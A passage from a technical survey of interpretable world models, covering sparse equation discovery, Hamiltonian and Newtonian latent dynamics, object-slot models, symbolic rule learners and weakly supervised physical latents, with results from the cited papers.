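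The exception was Pong, where the opponent's paddle moves regardless of what the agent does. A version that applied the constraint to only half of the latent state did best on the Atari datasets. A free-swinging pendulum presents the same difficulty as Pong, because whatever the motor does, gravity also changes the pendulum's speed by an amount that depends on its angle.

The constraint helps with interpretation by discouraging distorted coordinates. For example, if the action "right" adds 1 to a position x, it adds 3x² + 3x + 1 to x³, an amount that depends on x. But the constraint allows any affine mixture of the coordinates, because adding a fixed step to z also adds a fixed step to Lz for any matrix L. Every latent number could therefore still mix the positions of a cup and a knife. Saanum and colleagues could decode properties of the objects from z. Once they took the action into account,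 the message carried more information about the object that the action changes. This suggests that the message could help a person see what a prediction depends on, even if the latent coordinates have no separate meanings.

### The library, the number of variables and the missing names

A SINDy model can find only the terms that someone puts in its library. The library for the pendulum included sine, and Schmidt and colleagues supplied the correct polynomial degree. Without sine, a pendulum model would have to approximate it with several powers of the angle, and the approximation could fail for swings larger than those in the data. Schmidt and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed library with learned functions, which would remove this limit but could make the terms harder to understand.

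Adding every plausible term is impractical for large models. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, which combines both approaches with a recurrent network, notes that SINDy scales poorly to many variables. For LeWorldModel's 192 latent numbers, a library of terms up to second order would have 18,721 candidates per equation, or about 3.6 million coefficients in total. Even if 99% of the coefficients were zero, about 36,000 would remain, which is too many for a person to read.

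Sparsity also depends on the coordinates, and the shortest equation need not use the familiar ones. For example, a pendulum can be described by its frequency f and its phase, the fraction of the swing it has completed. The frequency stays constant during a swing and the phase advances at rate f, so the law has one term instead of the two it has in angle and speed. A smooth encoder could not represent this phase exactly, because the phase jumps from 1 back to 0 after every swing, and the pendulum test above ruled out these coordinates by allowing only one latent number. Without such obstacles, a search for the shortest rule might favor these coordinates over angle and speed, much as a long context led the orbit transformers to ellipses instead of forces.

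Finally, even when the equation is short, the meaning of its variables can remain unknown. Champion and colleagues recognised the Lorenz system because they had generated the data from it. They also acknowledge that the autoencoder, which connects the equation to the observations, is no easier to interpret than other neural networks. The problem is more serious for data with no known law. *Koopman-based linearization of preparatory EEG dynamics in Parkinson's disease* applies the design of Lusch and colleagues to brain recordings and compresses five measured numbers into three latent ones. The eigenvalues of such a model can show which patterns persist or oscillate, but other evidence is needed to identify what the three numbers represent in the brain.

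## Hamiltonian networks and NewtonianVAE: building mechanics into the latent state

A constraint based on classical mechanics, unlike SINDy, needs no library of candidate terms. The state consists of positions and momenta, and a single function, the energy, determines how they all change. A designer can build this form into the transition function and learn the energy function through training.

### Hamilton's equations for a mass on a spring

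Let q be the displacement of a mass m from its resting point and p its momentum (mass times velocity). If the spring has stiffness k, the energy is H = ½kq² + p²/2m. Hamilton's equations turn this energy into motion:

rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p
rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

With m = k = 1, the energy is H = (q² + p²)/2, and Hamilton's equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. The mass moves at velocity p, and the spring pulls it back with a force of −q. The energy changes at the rate q·p + p·(−q) = 0, so it stays constant. The same cancellation happens for any H that does not depend explicitly on time, so even a network that has learned the wrong energy function conserves that function.

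A computer has to advance these equations in steps, and a crude stepping method doesn't conserve energy. The update rule for the toy pendulum at the start of this reference multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, so the energy nearly doubles in one 63-step cycle. Hamiltonian models usually avoid this with the leapfrog method, which alternates between updating positions and momenta and keeps the energy nearly constant.

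### Hamiltonian Generative Networks

Toth, Jaegle and colleagues (2019), in *Hamiltonian Generative Networks*, applied this idea to images. Their model, HGN, works in four steps:

1. The encoder takes a sequence of frames and outputs the latent state at the first one. The designers arbitrarily label half of its numbers positions and the other half momenta.
2. A network computes a single number from the latent state, which serves as its energy.
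3. The program takes the derivatives of this energy and moves the state forward by Hamilton's equations.
4. The decoder draws each frame from the positions alone, because a still image does not show momentum.

Training minimises the pixel error over the whole rollout, with a penalty that keeps the encoder's output close to a normal distribution. The team tested HGN on simulated videos of a mass on a spring, a pendulum, and two and three bodies attracting each other. On the spring, its pixel error on new videos was about 17 times smaller than that of the earlier Hamiltonian Neural Network. The earlier model's energy often collapsed to zero, which stops all motion, so it drew the same average image at every step. HGN can also run a video backwards if the user reverses the sign of the time step, or at double speed if the user doubles its size.

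### Position and momentum can still trade places

Hamilton's equations do not determine which number is the position. Take the spring with H = (q² + p²)/2 and rotate its state by any angle θ:

Q = q·cos θ + p·sin θ
P = −q·sin θ + p·cos θ

The energy is now (Q² + P²)/2, the rate of change of Q is P, and the rate of change of P is −Q, so the energy and the equations have the same form as before. After a 90-degree rotation, Q is the old momentum and P is minus the old position, so a stretched spring at rest has a "position" of zero. The swirls from earlier sections are also possible, because they keep each point's distance from the centre and therefore its energy.

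Physicists call a change of coordinates canonical if the new variables also follow Hamilton's equations, though the formula for the energy may change. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for the spring in which one new coordinate is the phase of the oscillation and the other depends only on the energy. With one position and one momentum, any smooth change of coordinates that preserves areas and does not mirror the plane is canonical.

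HGN's decoder removes some of this freedom. If the latent state has only two numbers, the decoder cannot draw the mass from Q = q·cos θ + p·sin θ, because different positions can give the same Q. But HGN's latent state has 512 numbers, enough to hold two copies of the spring, each rotated by a different angle. Both copies follow Hamilton's equations, and their energies add up to the total energy. The decoder can then compute q from Q₁ and Q₂, even though both "positions" mix position with momentum, and the training loss does not rule this out.

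Higgins and colleagues therefore tested HGN's latent states only up to a canonical change of coordinates. They fitted a map from the latent state to the true positions and momenta, and required it to recover the true state with an R² above 0.9 and to preserve the form of Hamilton's equations up to a constant factor. For a latent state with one position and one momentum, the second condition means that the map scales all areas by the same factor.

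The original HGN failed on all 13 test systems. An improved version, HGN++, passed on two, both masses on springs. For two orbiting bodies, its predictions stayed accurate for about 450 steps after training on 60. The map recovered the true state with an R² of at least 0.91 but did not meet the second condition. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because a different map might have met both conditions. Still, a model can obey Hamilton's equations in its latent space and predict well without recovering the system's own mechanics.

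One of the successes was easy to interpret. The team trained HGN++ on springs with varying masses and colours, and seven of its latent numbers carried information. Two followed the true position and momentum, and the other five stayed constant during each video. By changing these constants one at a time, the researchers found that two controlled colour and one controlled the mass. Hamilton's equations allow this separation, because a latent position stays constant when the energy does not depend on its momentum, but they do not force it.

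### NewtonianVAE: actions as forces

HGN has no actions. In a robot, actions can help fix the coordinates, because the designer knows which motor each action drives. Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2020), in *NewtonianVAE*, use this knowledge. Their encoder turns each frame into a list of latent positions x, and the velocity v is the change in x since the previous frame divided by the time between them. An action u then works like a force:

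new v = v + Δt·(A·x + B·v + C·u)
new x = x + Δt·(new v)

The matrices A, B and C are diagonal, so the first action pushes only the first coordinate, the second action only the second, and so on. The entries of C are positive, so a positive action always pushes its coordinate upwards. The entries of B are negative and act as friction.

This rules out the exchange of position and momentum, since velocity is defined as the change in position. It also fixes the order and sign of the coordinates. Each coordinate can still have its own scale and zero point. It can probably also be stretched unevenly, because a network computes the matrix entries separately for each state. The equations do not strictly guarantee separate coordinates either, because that network takes the whole state and all the actions as input and could in principle compensate for some mixing.

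In tests, the coordinates came out as intended. The team trained on random movements of a point mass, a two-jointed arm and a simulated 3D robot. The latent positions matched the horizontal and vertical position of the point mass and the two joint angles of the arm. The test of their usefulness was a proportional controller, which always pushes towards the goal with a force proportional to the remaining distance:

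u = K·(x_goal − x)

This rule depends on how the latent axes are oriented. If an axis is reversed, the rule pushes away from the goal, and if the axes are rotated by 90 degrees, it pushes sideways. The rule reached the goals with NewtonianVAE but failed with Embed to Control, the 2015 model, and with a NewtonianVAE whose matrices were unrestricted. For the point mass, the latent spaces of both alternatives looked well organised. A more elaborate planner can compensate for their coordinates, so a successful planning test would not have revealed the difference.

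Simple control also makes it easier to learn from demonstrations. In one task, the arm had to touch three coloured balls in order. Jaques and colleagues split a demonstration into stretches, each with its own goal and proportional controller, and decoded the goals into images that a person could check. After one demonstration, this method reached all three balls, while a recurrent network trained on the same latent states reached 0.81 on average. With ten demonstrations both reached all three, but under random disturbances the method scored 2.01 and the network 1.42. The method also found the six goals in a recording of a real robot arm, but the team did not use it to control the arm.

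The design assumes that a push towards the goal gets the system there. This assumption fails for cart-pole, where a single motor must control both the cart and the pole, and for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it without first swinging it back and forth.

### A latent space shaped like 3D rotations

Mechanics can also determine the shape of the latent space. A satellite returns to its starting orientation after a full turn, so a latent number that keeps rising during the turn gives the same orientation two different values. Three numbers can't describe every orientation in space without a jump somewhere. *Learning Interpretable Dynamics from Images of a Freely Rotating 3D Rigid Body* (Mason, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a latent space in which every point is an orientation.

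Their encoder outputs six numbers, which the program treats as two arrows in space. It scales the first arrow to length 1, tilts the second until it is at a right angle to the first, and adds a third at right angles to both. Together, the three arrows describe an orientation. Two consecutive orientations give the angular velocity, and the rotational form of Hamilton's equations predicts the rest:

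rate of change of Π = Π × J⁻¹Π

Here Π is the angular momentum, × is the cross product, and J is the inertia matrix, which describes how the body's mass is distributed. The model learns J from the images. Multiplying J by a constant leaves the motion unchanged, so the model can learn the distribution of mass from the video but not the total mass.

The table shows pixel errors on new videos of tumbling blocks, multiplied by 1,000. One comparison model replaces the physical equations with an LSTM, and the other with a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change directly.

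| Object | Physical equations | LSTM | Neural ODE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prism, even density | 2.71 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Cube, even density | 3.97 | 21.64 | 9.43 |
| Prism, uneven density | 6.61 | 4.52 | 4.75 |
| Cube, uneven density | 4.85 | 7.51 | 7.94 |

The physical model did best on three of the four objects. The result for the uneven cube needs caution, because the inertia matrix that Mason and colleagues list for it would give some rotations negative energy, which is impossible for a real body.

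The learned orientations were closer together than the true ones. A different choice of reference directions would be harmless, but it can't explain this difference because it would preserve the distances between orientations. The constraint guarantees that the latent state is an orientation, but a person could still misjudge how far the object has turned. The tests also used a single object in an idealised scene, and each new object needs its own training.

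### Which parts of the physics helped prediction

Each paper on these models usually compared them on its own datasets. *Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) compared them on the same 17 datasets. These included springs, pendulums and orbiting bodies, some with friction or varying colours. They also included simulated molecules, a camera moving around a room and two simple games whose strategies change in cycles.

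All the main models shared the same encoder and decoder design and differed in how they moved the latent state:

- A Hamiltonian model derived the motion from a learned energy. A Lagrangian model did the same with velocities in place of momenta.
- A neural ODE learned the rates of change without any energy. One version trained only on forward prediction, and another also on backward prediction.
- Two discrete models made one jump per frame. One predicted the whole next state, and the other predicted the change from the current state.

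The team also tested standard recurrent networks. Training covered only 60 predicted steps, while the test rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. The score was the fraction of a rollout completed before the pixel error exceeded a fixed limit.

| Dataset | Better of the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models | Neural ODE, forward | Neural ODE, both directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on a spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
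| Spring with friction, varied colours | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Pendulum | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Two bodies | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Camera circling a room | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 16 molecules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural ODE trained in both directions did best overall, with the top forward score on 11 of the 17 datasets. Botev and colleagues conclude that the most useful parts of the physics are continuous time and reversibility, and they leave open why the full Hamiltonian form does worse.

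Predicting the change in state instead of the whole next state is simpler than building in mechanics, and the average ranks suggest it mattered most. It improved the discrete model's rank from 5.65 to 3.0 (lower is better). Moving to continuous time improved the rank only to 2.88, and training in both directions to 2.47. The two mechanical models ranked 4.18 and 4.47, but they could run backwards without extra training, and their accuracy varied less between rollouts on datasets they learned well.

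These scores measure how accurate the predicted images are, not how readable the latent states are. The general change-of-coordinates argument applies fully to a neural ODE, so its better predictions are no reason to prefer it for interpretation. But the comparison weakens the claim that Hamiltonian structure improves prediction, at least for these models.

### Friction, and rollouts a hundred times longer than training

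Real machines lose energy to friction, which Hamilton's equations for a single spring cannot express. The equations preserve areas in the plane of q and p, whereas friction draws different starting states towards the same resting state. The usual remedy is to add a friction term, −σp, so that the spring's p changes at the rate −q − σp. The energy then changes at the rate −σp², so it never increases if σ is at least zero.

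Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*. Their models combine a learned energy, a one-way friction term and a separate input for outside forces. The friction rate is the square of a learned number, so training cannot make it negative. They tested the design on charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, particles on an electromagnetic grid, and shallow water.

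In the cavity, a single trained model learned a friction rate of 0.481 where the true rate was 0.5, and 0.000012 where there was no friction. When the team let the rate take either sign, three of five models learned a slightly negative rate for the frictionless case, which wrongly adds energy. The guarantee that damping never raises the energy covers only a simple quadratic energy of the damped variables. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the same kind of damping raises a more complicated learned energy.

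Training episodes lasted 500 steps for the cavity and the grid and 200 for the water, while the long rollouts lasted 50,000 steps. In the frictionless cavity, all five structured models stayed bounded, but none of the five unstructured networks of similar size did. The structured models' energy error was typically about 1%, although it reached 5 to 12% in the worst episodes. Besides conserving a learned energy, a model needed that energy to rise steeply enough to confine the state. It also had to derive the force on a particle and the particle's effect on the field from the same energy term. When a network learned these two effects separately, they did not quite cancel, and only one of five models stayed bounded.

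### Changing a physical parameter

Wang and colleagues also asked what happens when a physical parameter takes a value that never occurred in training. Their answer is to tell the model how the parameter enters the equations. If θ is gravity, for example, the model has the form

θ·g(state) + h(state),

where training determines g and h. After training with gravity at 1.0, the water model predicted motion at 1.5 with a normalised error of 7 × 10⁻¹¹, no worse than usual. A model without this parameter map had an error of about 1. Results for the chaotic cavity were less precise. The structured model got the direction of rotation right when the charge changed sign, but its error for larger charges was about 0.45 after 1,000 steps.

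Without a map, the structured models also failed. Changing the width of the particles multiplied the usual error by 111 in the cavity and by 7 on the grid. Changing an exponent in the water's pressure law multiplied it by about a billion, mostly because the usual error is so small. If the usual error was about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, as in the gravity test, the larger error is only about 0.07. Models that received the missing map succeeded in all three cases.

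In these failures, the model still outputs a rollout, but the rollout is wrong, although the paper describes this as the model refusing to answer. The user therefore needs to know which parameters have a map. The designer can at least list those parameters in advance.

The models start from simulated physical states instead of learning an encoder from images. Wang and colleagues supply the variables, the form of the equations, and the place where friction acts. Their results show how much a model can learn once its coordinates have a meaning, but they don't show how to find such coordinates in a video. The three main systems also leave out collisions between solid objects, which don't fit smooth equations because they change velocities almost instantly.

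### Constraining the physics and leaving appearance free

Two proposals from 2026 would apply physical constraints only to the part of the world that matters for action. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, suggest giving each object its own position and momentum, updating these with Hamilton's equations, and leaving textures and lighting to a separate video generator. They add terms for friction and control, and a free correction term for contact and anything else the equations miss. Training would penalise this correction to keep it from replacing the physical terms.

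Cui and Ma offer no experiments to support this argument, and the correction term looks like its weak point. A collision needs a large, sudden correction, which the penalty discourages. If the penalty is too weak, the correction can become an ordinary unconstrained transition function. Cui and Ma list contact, soft objects and learning momenta from pixels as open difficulties.

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) argues more generally that a world model should keep the physical and causal information needed for control and discard variation in viewpoint, lighting and texture. The team still considers image reconstruction useful for finding out what the latent state has lost. Its argument for what to keep and what to discard is also conceptual rather than experimental.

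The older models provide some small-scale evidence. HGN++ kept colour in constants separate from the motion, and NewtonianVAE controlled an arm through its joint angles alone. But what counts as physics and what counts as appearance depends on the task. In NewtonianVAE's ball-touching task, the balls never moved, so a goal could be a fixed pair of joint angles. Jaques and colleagues note that a command such as "fetch the yellow ball" would need to work wherever the ball is. The latent state would then have to include the ball's position, and some part of the model would have to register its colour.

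## Dividing the state into objects, symbols and rules: from C-SWM to world models written as programs

Hamilton's equations describe how positions and momenta change, but a single latent number in a model that uses them can still mix the positions of a cup and a knife. Several models therefore reserve a separate part of the latent state for each object. Others replace the latent numbers with symbols and the transition network with rules or program code that a person can read.

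### C-SWM: one vector per object

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, built an early model of this kind, C-SWM. One of their tests was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with five different blocks. Each action moves one block by one square, unless the edge or another block is in the way. The model predicts the result in three steps:

1. A network turns the image into five masks, one for each slot. A slot is a part of the latent state intended for one object.
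2. A second network, shared by all slots, turns each mask into a short vector z_k. In the grid tests, this vector has two numbers.
3. A graph network computes a message e_ij for every pair of slots, and then the change in each slot, Δz_j = f(z_j, a_j, Σ e_ij), where a_j is the action on object j and the sum runs over the other slots. The messages allow a block's movement to depend on whether another block is in its way.

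The training loss is H + max(0, 1 − H̃), where H is the latent-prediction loss averaged over slots and H̃ is the average squared distance between the encodings of the true next image and a randomly chosen image. The second term prevents collapse, like the contrastive penalty in world2vec.

After a ten-step rollout, the encoding of the true outcome was the best match for the predicted latent state in 99.9% of cases. This fell to 89.7% without messages between slots, and to 24.1% with an undivided latent state. A version trained with pixel reconstruction instead of the contrastive loss reached only 1.4%.

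The latent states were also easy to read. When Kipf and colleagues plotted the two numbers for one block, the points formed a grid like the real one, though it was randomly rotated or mirrored. Arrows for the predicted moves joined neighbouring points, except where another block was in the way.

The loss does not require this grid. If someone shuffled the 25 points and the transition network learned the new moves, its predictions would be just as exact and the loss about the same. The grid probably forms because the network outputs a change in position, and, as in PLSM, that change is simplest when an action has the same effect everywhere.

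The representation can therefore still vary in two ways even when each slot holds one object. Objects can swap slots, which is harmless, and any invertible map can change an object's vector if the networks adjust to match. Because all slots share the same networks, the same map tends to apply to every object. The plots for different blocks were nearly identical, so someone who has learned to read one block can read the others.

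The design does not guarantee one object per slot. Kipf and colleagues point out that in their simulation of three orbiting bodies, the model could store the same description of the whole scene in every slot. In the grid, the actions help prevent this because the command to move a particular block always enters the same slot. This assignment is a form of supervision, although nobody labels the images. The learned objects varied between training runs in the orbiting-body simulation, which has no actions, and in the Atari games, where every slot receives a copy of the same action. The Atari latent states were also harder to interpret, and on Pong a model with one slot predicted better than models with three or five.

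### Slots that split, merge and drift

Newer models mostly build on Slot Attention, a 2020 method that divides each image patch's attention among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. *GOLeWM* (2026) traces how later work turned this method into dynamics models, including SOLD (2025), which added actions, and Causal-JEPA (2026), which learns to predict hidden slots from the others. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) notes that slots learned without labels are not guaranteed to match physical objects.

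Good planning is weak evidence that people can read a model's slots as objects. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained the same dynamics model on slot encoders of varying quality and tested it on Push-T, a block-pushing task. Planning success rose with slot quality (a correlation of 0.96). But with an encoder that split objects across slots and mixed them with the background, the planner still succeeded in 74.7% of trials, compared with 84.7% for well-separated slots.

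The same experiments tested whether slots help when the scene changes. The slot model performed well when objects had a new appearance, while LeWorldModel failed badly. DINO-WM, which has no slots but uses similar pretrained image features, was also fairly robust, so those features may explain more of the advantage than the division into objects does. All the models failed when the objects changed shape, which alters how they move on contact.

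Real videos are much harder than Push-T. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, measured how well slots cover the objects in YouTube videos. They counted an object as found if its overlap with some slot was at least half of the total area covered by the two. SlotContrast, a leading method from 2025, found 24.9% of objects, and their own method found 30.3%. In one video, SlotContrast split a person into torso, head and arm. Splitting is common because using more slots generally reduces the reconstruction error. Moon and colleagues therefore start training with two slots and add new ones where the error is highest. This reduced the average number of slots per detected object from 1.38 to 1.26. Their method helped little in crowded synthetic scenes, where the main problem is that one slot merges several small objects.

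Slots can also drift from one object to another. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, show a video in which a capsized kayak hides its kayaker. The kayaker's slot has to attend to something visible, so it moves to the hull, and another slot captures the kayaker when they reappear. A label attached to the first slot would then name the wrong object. Their remedy gives each slot an activation score α between 0 and 1:

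new slot = α · (slot computed from the current frame) + (1 − α) · (previous slot).

When α is near 0, the slot keeps its old content and contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the frame. On crowded videos with many hidden objects, this raised a tracking score from 8.1 to 36.2 out of 100, and the score was 23.7 for objects hidden for more than 20 frames. The older methods scored at most 7.2 even on objects that were never hidden, so better memory cannot explain the whole gain. Some of it probably comes from switching off surplus slots that would otherwise split objects.

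Moon, Nguyen and their colleagues studied video encoders, not complete dynamics models. A dynamics model that used these slots would inherit their errors.

### The Apperception Engine: a symbolic state with symbolic rules

In C-SWM and its successors, a neural network still computes the transitions. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tests a program whose state and transition rules both consist of symbols. The program takes a short sequence of sensor readings and searches for the smallest theory that explains them. A theory contains starting facts, rules and constraints, and may include hidden objects and properties. Facts persist from one step to the next unless a new fact contradicts them.

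The worked example has two sensors, a and b, with some readings missing. The lower rows show the readings that the simplest theory gives for every step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading of a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Reading of b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
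| Theory: a | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| Theory: b | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| Theory: hidden c | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

This theory adds a hidden sensor, c, and links the three in a ring from a to b to c and back to a. It has two rules:

- If X links to Y and X is on, then Y is on at the next step.
- If X links to Y and X is off, then Y is off at the next step.

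The theory has six starting facts (three sensor values and three links) and three elementary statements in each rule, for a total size of 12. In a second theory, each sensor cycles through three hidden states of its own, and the total size is 16. In a third, the sensors move around a ring of black and white cells, and the total size is 17.

All three theories give the same readings at every step. This is the symbolic counterpart of the change-of-coordinates argument. The program selects the first theory because it is the shortest, but no reading of a or b could show that c exists.

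Explaining the readings is not enough. A theory must also meet four "unity conditions":

1. In every state, a chain of relations links each pair of objects. The ring does this in the example.
2. Every property and relation belongs to a constraint that excludes alternatives. For example, a sensor is either on or off, and it links to exactly one other sensor.
3. Every state satisfies all the constraints.
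4. Every pair of consecutive states satisfies the rules that describe change.

Removing the second condition reduced accuracy on one set of tasks from 97.3% to 5.3%. If "on" and "off" don't exclude each other, a sensor that has been both stays both forever. Removing the first condition changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points on the three sets of tasks tested.

The table shows the main results. A task counts as solved only if the program predicts every hidden reading correctly.

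| Tasks | Number | Average input | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cellular automata (rows of cells that follow a fixed rule) | 256 | 154 bits | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 214 bits | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 28 bits | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 266 bits | 85.0% |
| Objects that pass behind others | 20 | 109 bits | 90.0% |

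Neural networks did far worse on the first three sets, although each network had only one short sequence to learn from. The search was slow for such small inputs. Each task had a four-hour limit, and tasks in the last two sets took more than two hours on average. All eight failures on the rhythms and tunes occurred because the program ran out of time or memory. The researchers also supplied some knowledge, such as the order of the alphabet, and the data contained no noise.

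A readable theory can still contain symbols whose meaning has to be inferred. In one letter puzzle, the program invented a property called q₁. Evans and colleagues could tell from the rules that it marks objects whose letter moves one place along the alphabet after each visit. That was feasible with three rules, but it would probably be harder with the 16 rules in the theory for a mazurka rhythm.

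### Programs that a language model writes and repairs

A language model can propose rules more quickly than an exhaustive search. WorldCoder (2024) uses one to write a Python program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. It proposes, tests and repairs the program in a loop.

1. The language model's first draft adds 1 to the player's x-coordinate whenever the action is "right".
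2. The system runs the draft on recorded transitions. Most match, but in one the player is next to a wall at x = 3 and stays there, while the program gives x = 4.
3. The language model receives the failed case and changes the program so that the player moves only if the next square is free.
4. The system tests the new version on all the recordings and repeats the loop if any of them fail.

A person can read the resulting program and see which line changed because of the failed case. But more than one program may fit the recordings. If the only wall in the data is at x = 4, the rule "never go beyond x = 3" passes the same tests as "stop at walls". The two rules give different predictions only in a level with a different layout.

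According to *PoE-World* (2025), WorldCoder struggles beyond simple grid worlds because it has to find one large program that describes everything. PoE-World instead combines many small programs as a product of experts, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose a ball is moving right, and one program gives it a probability of 0.8 of reaching position 11 and 0.2 of returning to position 9. Another program, for balls near a paddle, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the combined prediction is 31% for position 11 and 69% for position 9.

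*PoE-World* used a brief demonstration to build models that supported planning in Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. An engineer can repair one small program without rewriting the rest. However, neither program in the ball example contains the 69%, so a reader has to understand both what each program does and how the programs combine.

### A proposal to build models from reusable mechanisms

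Posner and colleagues propose a more general design, which they call a mechanistic world model. It has four parts:

- types, such as position, velocity or mass
- variables, each with a type
- mechanisms, which are functions that accept only variables of certain types
- bindings, which determine which variables each mechanism acts on in a particular system.

A model could learn one mechanism for springs and reuse it for any number of them by binding it to each spring's position, velocity and stiffness. Training would minimise the prediction error over many systems, plus a penalty for complicated variables and mechanisms and a second penalty that encourages reuse. A model that learned gravity this way would apply the same law to every solar system.

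This is a proposal without experiments, and Posner and colleagues say that no existing system carries it out in full. They compare ten earlier methods on six criteria, including whether a method discovers variables and whether it could scale, and find that none meets more than four.

Even in a successful model of this kind, the variables would be unlabelled. Their types are roles that emerge in training, so a person would still have to recognise that one of them is velocity. The penalty on complexity would mainly discourage nonlinear rewritings. It would leave the units of each variable free, because rescaling hardly makes a theory more complicated. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory fully explains when such variables and mechanisms are identifiable.

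### Where the symbols come from

Like SINDy's sparse equations, symbolic rules and programs are only as readable as their variables, and most of these systems are given their variables instead of learning them. Evans and colleagues assume that the sensor readings have already been converted into symbols. Posner and colleagues write that program models such as PoE-World need symbolic inputs and have so far been limited to symbolic reasoning and game-like settings. A robot with a camera would need a neural network to produce those symbols, so some of the difficulty of interpreting the model would move from the transition rule to perception.

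The Apperception Engine's 90% success rate on hidden objects is not evidence that symbolic rules solve the kayaker problem. Its input names each moving object whenever the object is visible, so the program never has to decide whether an object that reappears is the one that disappeared, which is where slots fail in real videos.

Errors in perception can also corrupt the rules. If an object detector loses the kayaker behind the hull, the kayaker vanishes in the recorded transitions. A language model asked to repair the program might then add a rule that people disappear next to capsized kayaks. The resulting program would be readable and match the recordings, but it would describe the world incorrectly.

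Moving the black box still helps, because a person can compare the extracted positions with the video frame, which is much easier than checking a latent state of 192 unnamed numbers. They can then inspect every step of a rollout and trace a failed prediction to a wrong starting fact or a wrong rule. This works less well for properties that people can't see, such as mass or drag.

Learning the variables and the rules together might reduce the errors, since a detector that loses the kayaker would be penalized for breaking the rule that people don't simply disappear. C-SWM learns objects and transitions together, but its clearest successes are in small grid worlds. Extracting the symbols may be a minor part of the problem in simple games, but it is probably most of the problem in the YouTube videos, where even the better method found fewer than a third of the objects.

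## Physically Interpretable World Models: naming latent variables with weak labels and known physics

The scrambled toy pendulum, which uses w = speed + 5·angle² in place of the speed, predicts every frame correctly. Now suppose the speed has been measured in a few frames, and training penalises the squared difference between the second latent number and the measurement. When the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 0.2, the measured speed is 0 and w is 0.2, so the scrambled version has a squared error of 0.04 and the original has none.

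A label gives one latent number a name and a unit, and even settles harmless choices such as radians or degrees. Smoothness penalties, short equations and energy functions can't do this, because none of them refers to a measured quantity. Labels are hard to get because exact measurements are rare outside simulators, and sensors such as GPS and radar often give only a rough range, like a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second.

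*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) presents PIWM, a model designed to learn from such rough labels. The paper defines a model as physically interpretable if some of its latent numbers correspond to physical variables and change over time as the physics requires. This definition is stricter about the state than that of Peper and colleagues, from the same research group, because a separate map from latent to physical states is not enough.

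### PIWM's encoders and its known equation

PIWM comes in one-stage and two-stage versions. In the one-stage version, a single encoder outputs a physical part p, such as positions and angles, and a visual part v for everything else in the image. Its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖p − μ‖² + β·K(v),

where x̂ is the reconstructed image, μ is the label, and K(v) keeps the visual part close to a standard bell curve.

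The two-stage version first trains an ordinary image autoencoder with 64 latent numbers z and freezes its encoder. A small transformer then turns z into a list p that contains only physical variables. The loss for this stage is

λ₁‖p − μ‖² + λ₂‖z − g(p)‖²,

where g is a network that tries to rebuild the image code from the physical variables. Both versions also have a discrete variant, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a table of 512 codes.

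The transition function is an equation that the designers already know, apart from 4 to 10 parameters. It takes the last two physical states, so it can work out velocities from their differences. For a small racing car, the team used an approximate bicycle model. In its textbook form, the heading changes by

Δt · speed · tan(steering angle) / L

at each step, where L is the distance between the axles. If the car drives at 1 metre per second with a steering tangent of 0.3 and turns by 1 radian per second, L must be 0.3 metres. Training finds such parameters by rolling the equation forward and comparing the predicted physical states with later labels.

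Mao and colleagues freeze the encoders before this last stage. The equation therefore constrains how the physical variables change over time but doesn't affect how the encoders compute them, so only the labels determine what each variable represents.

### What interval labels leave open

The labels in the experiments come from true states with added errors. Suppose speeds range from 0 to 10 metres per second and the interval width, δ, is 10% of that range. For a true speed of 1.3, the program picks a random centre between 0.8 and 1.8. If it picks 1.5, the interval runs from 1 to 2. It then draws 50 values from this interval, and their average, about 1.5, is the label μ.

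Mao and colleagues call this strictly weaker than training on noisy labels, because the model never receives even a corrupted version of the true state. But their loss uses only the average of the 50 values, which is the true speed plus a random error of up to about half a metre per second, so the distinction doesn't seem to apply there.

These errors also cancel out, because the centre is as likely to be too high as too low, and a squared-error loss is smallest when the encoder outputs the average label for each state. With enough data, the encoder should learn 1.3, leaving the named variable fully determined.

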